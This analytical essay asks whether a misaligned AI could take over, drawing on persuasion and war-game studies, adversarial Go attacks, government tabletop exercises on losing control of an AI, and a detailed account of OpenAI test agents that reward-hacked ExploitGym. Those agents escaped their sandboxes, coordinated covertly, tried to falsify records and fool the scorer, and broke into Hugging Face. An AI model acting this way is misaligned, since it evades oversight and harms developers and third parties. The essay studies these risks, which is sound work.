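The available comparisons of AI and human forecasters are dated. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) cites a Metaculus report on its forecasting contests in the first quarter of 2025, titled "Pro forecasters crush bots". Later that year, *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) described language models as approaching human forecasters but not yet surpassing them, although groups of models had sometimes done as well as people. AI systems have since improved so much in other fields that people may no longer be ahead.

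*From Prediction to Foresight* reports that help from a language model made human forecasters 23% more accurate. Better AI forecasting could therefore help defenders too, as long as the AI advising them isn't the one they are defending against.

There may also be a limit to what anyone can predict about societies, and nobody knows where it is. Forecasting contests also differ from conflicts because an election result doesn't depend on who forecast it, whereas a government that suspects an AI of predicting its next move can choose a different one.

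### Persuasion

Persuasion gives much quicker feedback, because a persuader can soon see whether the other person has changed their mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compares AI systems with people who had practised persuasion for years. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

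The human persuaders included professional canvassers, debaters from the world championships, and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. These experts could choose their own issues, research them in advance, practise live for hours, and win £1,000 bonuses, but the AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, which measured real donations to Save the Children, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

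Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. This suggests that the AI didn't understand people any better than they did, but a real attacker wouldn't accept those limits.

The result weakens the case that an early AI would fail at persuasion for lack of skill. But all the conversations were in text, whereas the canvassers usually work on doorsteps. Giving to a children's charity is also easier to justify than helping an AI escape. A technician who got an odd request could ask a colleague or call the manager, and the AI would then have to persuade several people who were discussing the request with each other.

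### Bluffing in a simulated nuclear crisis

Bluffing is harder to learn because the opponent is also trying to mislead you. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

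On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

The models bluffed without being told to. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it went further than it had announced on 60% to 70% of its moves. But skill in one type of crisis did not carry over to another. The table shows the results of the games between different models. Some of the games had a fixed final turn.

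| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents learned they could safely pressure it. When it faced certain defeat on a known date, it attacked. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then launched a large nuclear strike, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to do what it announced, and predicted a conventional attack. In another game Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still expected only another threat.

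Anyone who had studied GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have thought it harmless. This is a small, concrete case of Yudkowsky's worry about testing weak systems. Adding a deadline was enough to change the model's behaviour, without any plot laid long in advance.

The models might also learn bad habits by practising against each other. The game offered eight ways to make concessions, from a small gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever used one. Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Michaels cites research on war games played by American officials and experts, and many of those games involved no nuclear escalation. An AI that had practised only against such models might badly misjudge a human government that was willing to back down.

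The samples are small, with only three to five games for each pair of models under a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines also came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. The models didn't train on the results, so the games tested their skill without improving it. A developer could use such a simulation for training, but the models would then learn to win by Payne's rules, and nobody knows how closely those rules match the behaviour of real governments.

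### Beating a superhuman Go program

Board games avoid this difficulty because players practise under the real rules, but practice can still leave gaps. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games.

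The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds that ring from the outside. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. The attack could work even when KataGo examined about ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the tactic and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

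The attacking program isn't good at Go, and human amateurs can beat it easily. This is a problem for the contest models, which give each player a single strength. In the difference form, the attacker's 97% win rate against KataGo implies an advantage of about 3.5. If an amateur beats the attacker 88% of the time, the amateur has an advantage of 2 over the attacker and so about 5.5 over KataGo. The formula then gives the amateur a better than 99% chance of beating KataGo, but an amateur playing normally would have almost no chance.

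KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an adapted form of an earlier attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developers added positions from that attack too, but a further variation won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. The repairs made the attack less effective but did not remove the weakness, which involves shapes that humans can easily handle correctly.

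An AI that had trained against other AIs and simulated officials could have a similar blind spot about real people. Defenders could have one about AIs, because they have practised against human intruders. Even after defenders fix the weakness behind one attack, a slightly different version of it might still work, as happened with KataGo.

The researchers found KataGo's weakness by playing against it over and over, at no risk to themselves. Defenders could search a saved copy of a suspect AI for weaknesses in the same way. The AI couldn't do this to a government, but it could try small deceptions on many companies and officials, and the victims might take them for ordinary fraud.

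A Go program is an imperfect stand-in for a misaligned AI or the humans defending against it, because it can't pause mid-game to ask whether something strange is going on. People can do this, and language models can to some extent. But Gemini suspected a trick in Payne's simulation and still made the wrong forecast.

### Planning a whole campaign

The skills that go into a takeover get very different amounts of feedback.

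| Skill | Feedback for an AI | Feedback for the defenders | What practice leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Thousands of questions with known answers | The same kind of questions, but far fewer of them | Opponents who react to the forecast |
| Persuasion | Large numbers of conversations, if developers measure the results | Sales, fundraising and political campaigns | Targets who are on their guard |
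| Bluffing | Games and simulated crises, mostly against other AIs | Negotiations, and a few real crises | An unfamiliar kind of opponent |
| Planning a campaign | Simulations with invented rules | Exercises, history and occasional wars | Most of what would decide the outcome |

An AI has more opportunity to practise the first two skills than any person does. Planning a campaign gets the least feedback of the four, partly because it requires combining the other three. An AI could rehearse its plan against simulated people, but the rehearsal would help only as far as those people behaved like real ones.

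Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested how well language models could imitate people in a crisis. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the American president during an invented confrontation between an aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Halfway through the game, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews, and the teams had to plan a response. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, simulating the discussion within each team.

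GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models did no better than the oldest. The simulated advisers agreed with each other far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. An AI that practised against simulated officials like these would be unprepared for a cabinet that argued, leaked or changed its mind.

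These models are old, and later ones may imitate people much better. The experiment also can't show whether the models or the experts gave better advice, because the researchers designed the game without a best choice. Agreement with experts is a weak test of skill when the experts haven't faced the situation either. Defenders have the opposite problem in their own exercises, where somebody has to guess how a hostile AI would behave.

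Real wars don't make planners reliable either. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts defends strategy, which he defines as a plan for using military means to achieve political ends, against ten arguments that it can't work in practice. He still concludes that the prospects of successfully carrying out any particular strategy are "weak at best". If this is true of commanders with centuries of military history to draw on, an AI's first plan for taking over the world probably wouldn't survive intact, and neither would the defenders' plan for stopping it. Both sides would soon be improvising, and the AI would have had far more practice at winning over one official than at predicting what a government would do once that official reported it.

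## How fast and how united human institutions are in a crisis they have only rehearsed

When an official reports that an AI has made a strange request, somebody has to realise what the report means, work out who or what is behind the request, choose a response and carry it out. People who think a clumsy AI could still win often assume that governments would do this slowly and quarrel along the way. The French command's slow response in 1940 shows how much damage such delay can do.

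Nobody has seen a government respond to an AI takeover attempt, so most of the evidence comes from *tabletop exercises*, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. Officials have also rehearsed for a few crises that later happened, which gives us some idea of how useful rehearsals are.

### Four delays

To stop an attack, defenders have to notice that something is wrong, work out who or what caused it, decide what to do, and act. Each step takes time, and disagreement can make it take longer.

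The first people to notice a misbehaving AI will probably work for the company that built it, and they may prefer to call the problem a software fault. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that early warning relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Governments and companies also have no agreed list of warning signs.

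Identifying the attacker requires evidence that companies, intelligence agencies and foreign governments hold separately, and each may want to protect its own secrets. Departments then disagree about the response because they answer for different kinds of harm. Energy officials, for example, want to keep the power on, while security officials may want to cut it off. A president who decides to shut down infected machines still has to persuade or compel the companies that own them, some of which are abroad.

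Disagreement matters more when everyone has to agree before anyone can act. Suppose five bodies, such as two agencies, two companies and an allied government, each have an 80% chance of being ready to act within a day, independently of the others. If all five must consent, the chance that they act within a day is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is ready within a day is 99.97%. Divided defenders can therefore be quick when each controls its own part of the defence, as a bank does when it disconnects its own network. They will also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of overreacting to a harmless fault, the chance that at least one does is about 23%.

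### A rogue AI in a two-hour meeting

The closest thing to a rehearsal for a takeover attempt is RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players took the roles of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

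The four runs had 50 players in total. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between runs. In the third, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate with anyone, and nobody knew what their goals were.

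Attribution was the biggest difficulty in the first turn. If China had launched the attack, players thought it would be an act of war and that the United States should quickly prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess could have ruined the right response.

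The players got round some of this by looking for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They also wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but in every run they doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also couldn't say how the shutdowns would affect the economy.

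In every run, the players wanted to strike back once they learned the attacker was an AI, but they didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks they would need to coordinate a response. In two runs, players discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

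The exercise only partly supports the idea that defenders are divided. In every run, players agreed that they needed international cooperation, including with China, once they knew an AI was responsible. Much of their earlier disagreement came from not knowing who had attacked them. But these players had no budgets or careers to protect, so real departments may not agree as easily once the facts are clear.

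### What a week of uncertainty costs

The scenario's designers chose the week between the two turns, so it doesn't measure how long attribution would really take. We can still use it to see why delay matters. Suppose an AI's reach, such as the number of computers it controls, doubles every *d* days until the defenders act. If the total delay is *T* days, its reach grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Suppose also that noticing takes two days, attributing takes seven, deciding takes two and acting takes three. The table shows how much the AI grows in that time, and how much less it grows if the defenders speed up part of their response.

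| Change to the response | Total delay | Growth if reach doubles every 2 days | Growth if reach doubles every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 128 times | 4 times |
| Attribution takes half as long | 10.5 days | 38 times | 2.8 times |
| Plans made in advance remove the delay in deciding and cut acting to 1 day | 10 days | 32 times | 2.7 times |
| Defenders act without waiting for attribution | 7 days | 11 times | 2 times |
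| Plans made in advance, and no waiting for attribution | 3 days | 2.8 times | 1.3 times |

No-regret measures save the most time here because attribution is the longest delay. Slow defenders do far worse against a fast-growing AI than against one that doubles its reach weekly. All these numbers are invented except the week for attribution, and a real AI would spread more slowly as it ran out of poorly protected machines. The table also keeps the time to notice the AI at two days, although a careful AI might go unnoticed for months.

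### Cabinets and companies

In table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, senior officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues), published by RAND Europe in July 2026, describes the exercises, which RAND Europe developed with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played the cabinet of a country that had backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

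Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the state had treated as a strategic asset. Officials had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating what they were facing, because nobody had agreed beforehand when a series of attacks becomes a national emergency. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring the original developer could no longer solve the problem.

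The officials found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. The attackers in these exercises were human criminals, so the exercises don't show how a cabinet would deal with an AI that had its own aims. But a rogue AI from a favoured national company would create the same conflict of interest, and the company would again know more than the government.

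*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND scenario, in which China announced a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year and an American company then claimed to have already reached it. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time they had. A real cabinet could divide in the same way if an AI company asked for help during a takeover attempt.

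RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, about a Chinese campaign that exploited public anger about AI and led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide in time whether they were seeing protest, foreign influence, hacking or sabotage. State and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Signs of foreign interference then appeared, so the players had to consider both dangers at once.

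RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, and its *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17, probably with some overlap. RAND continued the series on 16 November 2026 with *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), which covers 26 games about severe economic disruption from AI.

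### What a scripted opponent leaves out

No adversary responds to the players in these exercises. In Robot Insurgency, the story went on to its second turn regardless of what the players had recommended in the first, so they never found out whether isolating the data centres would have worked. A real AI might have moved its copies before the order went out, or made a mistake that gave it away. A fixed story leaves out such moves and mistakes, which are most of what would decide the contest.

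Partway through the series, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs and more than 1,400 hours of play. He describes the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback into a largely speculative field. Players do learn whether colleagues find their ideas sensible and which tools they lack. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill require people to learn whether their decisions worked, and a player who recommends an electromagnetic pulse can't learn that from colleagues' reactions.

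The design of the exercises also affects their findings. Note-takers looked for capabilities and plans that the players wished they had, so the reports list what is missing. The scenarios are set at most 18 months ahead and assume that little else in the world has changed. A two-hour exercise can't show how tired officials behave on the fifth day of a crisis. This design might make the defenders look better or worse than they would be in practice. A real government would have thousands of technicians working on the problem while the committee talked, but its agencies would also have quarrels that a two-hour meeting leaves no time for.

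The four Robot Insurgency runs also had few players, 50 in total, whereas NATO's October 2026 exercise, Steadfast Duel, had about 8,000 participants from 32 countries.

Some people doubt that such scenarios are useful evidence. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that the cybersecurity debate has followed the same script for thirty years: experts describe a catastrophe as inevitable, the press treats the scenario as evidence of the threat, and everyone assumes that only disaster will make politicians act. He has a point about the danger, since imagining a robot insurgency doesn't make one more likely. But an exercise can still reveal that nobody currently knows whom to call or which machines to switch off.

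RAND could learn more by turning the exercise into an experiment. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might have a tool for quick attribution, or infrastructure that is already better protected. If some groups had the tool and others didn't, the researchers could at least measure how it changed the players' decisions.

### A pandemic that officials had rehearsed

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services rehearsed a pandemic in Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new flu virus home from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The planners projected 110 million American infections and 586,000 deaths.

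A draft report in October described confusion about which agency was in charge. States couldn't easily find out what equipment the federal government had, and cities and states made different decisions about closing schools. COVID-19 reached the country about three months later, and all these problems recurred. Reported American deaths passed the projected 586,000 in May 2021 and one million a year later.

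The exercise predicted well how the response would fail, but officials had only a few months to fix the problems and didn't. It missed other problems because it used a flu virus, which laboratories already knew how to test for. In early February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits for the real virus, and most state laboratories couldn't test on their own until the end of the month. This lengthened the delay in noticing the virus, which should have been the easiest delay to shorten after a rehearsal.

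In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, among other things. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54. By the end of 2021, New Zealand had reported about 50 COVID-19 deaths and the United States more than 800,000.

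Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues found in a 2020 *PLOS ONE* article that wealthy countries' scores on the Global Health Security Index didn't predict how well they coped early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, also found no meaningful link between measures of preparedness and infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

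But such comparisons can mislead, since countries with good health systems count deaths more thoroughly and often have older populations. After adjusting for both, Ledesma and colleagues found in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 that countries with higher scores did have lower death rates. The link did not appear in other estimates of excess deaths, though, and some of the study's researchers had helped produce the index. Preparedness probably helped somewhat, but much less than the ranking suggested.

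South Korea's good results fit its ranking of ninth in the index. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the country changed its rules so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 its health experts rehearsed their response to a family returning from China with a mysterious pneumonia. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases, officials asked about twenty companies to develop tests, and they approved the first test a week later. By the end of 2021 the United States had reported more than twenty times as many deaths per person as South Korea.

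South Korea and the United States had both rehearsed for an outbreak, but South Korea had recently suffered a real one and changed its laws in response. This fits the view that people learn more from surviving a failure than from an exercise. One country's success can't prove it, since South Korea also differed from the United States in its geography, its health system and much else.

### Plans for losing control of an AI

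Nobody has published a comparable index for AI, and preparation is at an earlier stage than it was for pandemics in 2019. Governments had already dealt with flu, SARS and Ebola, and they broadly agreed on what a pandemic was. By contrast, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research found no agreed definition of losing control of an AI. Their own definitions range from deviations, which do limited harm, to a permanent loss of control that ends in human extinction. Without a shared definition, officials could ignore an early warning, or raise the alarm over something minor and make people less likely to listen the next time.

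Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, try to help people notice sooner that they are losing control of an AI. They adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks, and chose seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Their scale runs from 0, when nobody has observed any of these signs, to 5, when control has failed and corrections no longer work. Sporadic incidents in real use are level 2, and widespread incidents with evidence of deliberate concealment are level 4.

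The scale would help the officials who argued about whether they were in a crisis, provided that governments and companies agreed to use it. But the three researchers who wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology left the measures that should follow from the warnings to later publications. An AI that hid its behaviour well could also keep the reading low.

For the other end of the crisis, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out ways to contain an AI that is already out of control. Responders would target the things it needs to keep running: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. For accidents, such as trading programs that interact too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock markets. For an AI that is deliberately resisting, he recommends steps that escalate with the danger:

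| Severity | Response to a resisting AI |
|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, and other AIs working against it |
| Class 1 | Shutting down networks, denying it computers, and a coordinated international response |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

After containment, responders must still remove the AI, because dormant copies could restart once the power returned. Gruetzemacher also wants countries to stockpile food and medicine and add backup power, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it. This is perhaps the most useful point in the plan, because energy and security officials also have less to argue about if a blackout won't kill many people.

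He deliberately leaves out detecting and verifying the loss of control, and says little about how rival governments would cooperate. His plan therefore mostly covers how to act, while the players in Robot Insurgency were stuck on attribution. Somani and colleagues cover more of the response, recommending regular drills, clear escalation rules, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They think containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone detects it.

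The American government has rehearsed some of the cooperation this would need. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, from the country's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes two exercises on AI security incidents with companies, federal agencies and foreign partners. CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook for working together.

Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), which reprints an Axios report from October, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies also rehearsing for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI told Axios that it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable. Much of the planning is about educating members of Congress,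 which might produce better laws after a disaster but would do little to stop one in progress.

### When the danger is plain

The opposing view is that institutions look slow in exercises because the evidence is ambiguous, and that they move quickly once it is clear. A Democratic congressional aide cited COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crash to Axios as crises in which American politicians cooperated. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Two weeks later the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the banks, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. Eighteen days is very fast for a law of that size, though an AI's reach would grow more than 500-fold in that time if it doubled every two days.

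Some institutions are much faster. On 11 September 2001 aviation officials, for the first time ever, ordered every aircraft over the United States to land, and about 4,500 did so within roughly two and a half hours. But the hijackings had been noticed too late. The military had only nine minutes' warning of the first hijacked plane, and no more than that for any of the other three.

Institutions can also recognise a false alarm quickly if they have prepared for one. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario spread by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American air defence command, and fighter aircraft took off in response. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes. Officials facing an AI may have no such check, because the AI could be controlling the computers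 they would use to find out what was happening.

The speed of the defence therefore depends partly on the AI's skill. A careful AI could keep each incident small and make it look like crime or the work of a foreign government, so that officials would still be arguing about who was responsible while the AI spread. A clumsy one might reveal itself in an obvious attack, which would shrink the first three delays to hours but might not shorten the fourth. Aviation officials could clear the sky in 2001 because they had authority over every aircraft in it, and nearly all the pilots were trying to help. Nobody has that kind of authority over the world's computers, and an AI that had seized some of them would be trying to keep them running.

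## What happened when AI agents met real defenders

When RAND ran its exercises, AI agents that broke into computers on their own initiative existed only in the scenarios. In July 2026, several hundred such agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI was running the agents but didn't know what they were doing. They were trying to cheat on a test they were taking, not to take over anything.

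The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves it got in. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing such work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them away from each other and from the internet.

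Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to pass, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

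| 2026 | The agents | The defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reach the internet from OpenAI's research environment | An OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator control of the software store | An alert leads staff to the test, and they advise letting it continue |
| 4–7 July | Overload the store until it fails | OpenAI finds the intrusion, rebuilds the store and resumes testing |
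| 8 July | Reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI doesn't detect it |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack and cuts off access |
| 16–17 July | Remain active inside OpenAI | Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is safe |
| 19–20 July | Take control of more of OpenAI's own systems | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect it to Hugging Face |

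### Thousands of failures and one success

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions that the attacking agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's summary, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That is about 160 an hour. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July alone. Hugging Face said in its timeline that most of the actions "failed" and "went nowhere", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. But the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

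In the twenty-step calculation, a single failure ruined the whole plan. Here a failure usually cost the agents a few seconds, and they tried something else. Suppose an attempt to get past some barrier works with probability s, and each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting somebody who then stops the attack. If the agents can keep trying for as long as nobody stops them, their chance of getting past the barrier is

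s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

The table shows what this gives if only one attempt in a hundred works.

| Chance that a failed attempt gets the attack stopped | Chance of passing one barrier | Chance of passing five barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 62% |
| 1% | 50% | 3% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.01% |

An attacker that fails 99% of the time will therefore probably get past five barriers if only one failure in a thousand makes anybody act, but will almost always lose if one in a hundred does. These numbers are invented, but they show why the agents' high failure rate didn't protect Hugging Face. Only alerts that end the attack count towards d, so the ones OpenAI received on 27 June and 5 July don't, because they did no more than interrupt the agents.

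Trying repeatedly works for hacking because one failed login looks like the thousands of others that any large company receives. An AI that tried to bribe a general and failed would be much more likely to be detected, and it couldn't try the same general a hundred times.

### Cheating an examiner who wasn't there

The agents solved the technical part of their problem within four hours by finding a universal cheat for ExploitGym, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher who took part in the investigation. The cheat let them work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. As far as METR could tell, they could then have submitted the flag and passed.

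They didn't, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had found the flag by the wrong route. OpenAI hadn't included that check, but the agents spent the next several days trying to fool it. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the record of their actions, and interfere with the scoring.

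METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. Hugging Face thinks they wanted the answers. OpenAI wrote that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. That is true of the break-in, but METR found that the agents did not find a general way past the scorer in the period it examined.

The agents did well where they got fast feedback, such as when they ran a command on a computer and learned within seconds whether it had worked. But nobody told them how the scorer worked, and an agent stopped running once it handed in its answer, so it couldn't report its result to the others. The agents recognised this problem and set up automatic signals to send back information after an agent had finished. They also persuaded some agents to risk their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. Even so,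 they kept the false belief. Most of them were copies of one model and relied on the same paper, so there was little chance that one would independently question the belief.

titotal expects an early AGI to make this kind of mistake about an institution, one that nobody has had a reason to correct, and hopes such mistakes will make a takeover fail. Here the mistake caused the attack, since agents that understood the scorer could have passed the test without attacking Hugging Face. Poor judgement about people may make an AI more likely to start a conflict, even if it also makes the AI less likely to win.

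### How the agents organised themselves

One agent became a manager. It told itself to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for risky experiments. The agents agreed on words for putting work on hold or vetoing it, to avoid damaging each other's projects, but they still quarrelled at times.

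METR thinks the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. It also says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents. Some experiments crashed the machines the agents were running on.

Once the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they tended to help their "peers". This resembles Carlsmith's worry that AIs might join another AI's rebellion without having planned to. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate, so the episode is weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would help each other.

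The agents had also practised, although nobody had intended them to. CyberScoop's coverage of OpenAI's findings dates the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that training had rewarded the research model for some of its cheating, and that the model's attempts to probe forbidden parts of its surroundings had become more frequent during one of its training runs. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. No AI had practised a takeover, but this one had been getting feedback on how to evade its developer's controls.

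Agents could also use what other agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found stored keys and code from the earlier intrusion and used them to regain administrator control of the software store. OpenAI had stopped neither group by then.

### Alerts that didn't stop anything

OpenAI noticed its agents' behaviour several times before the attack. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among the signs the company missed or failed to act on.

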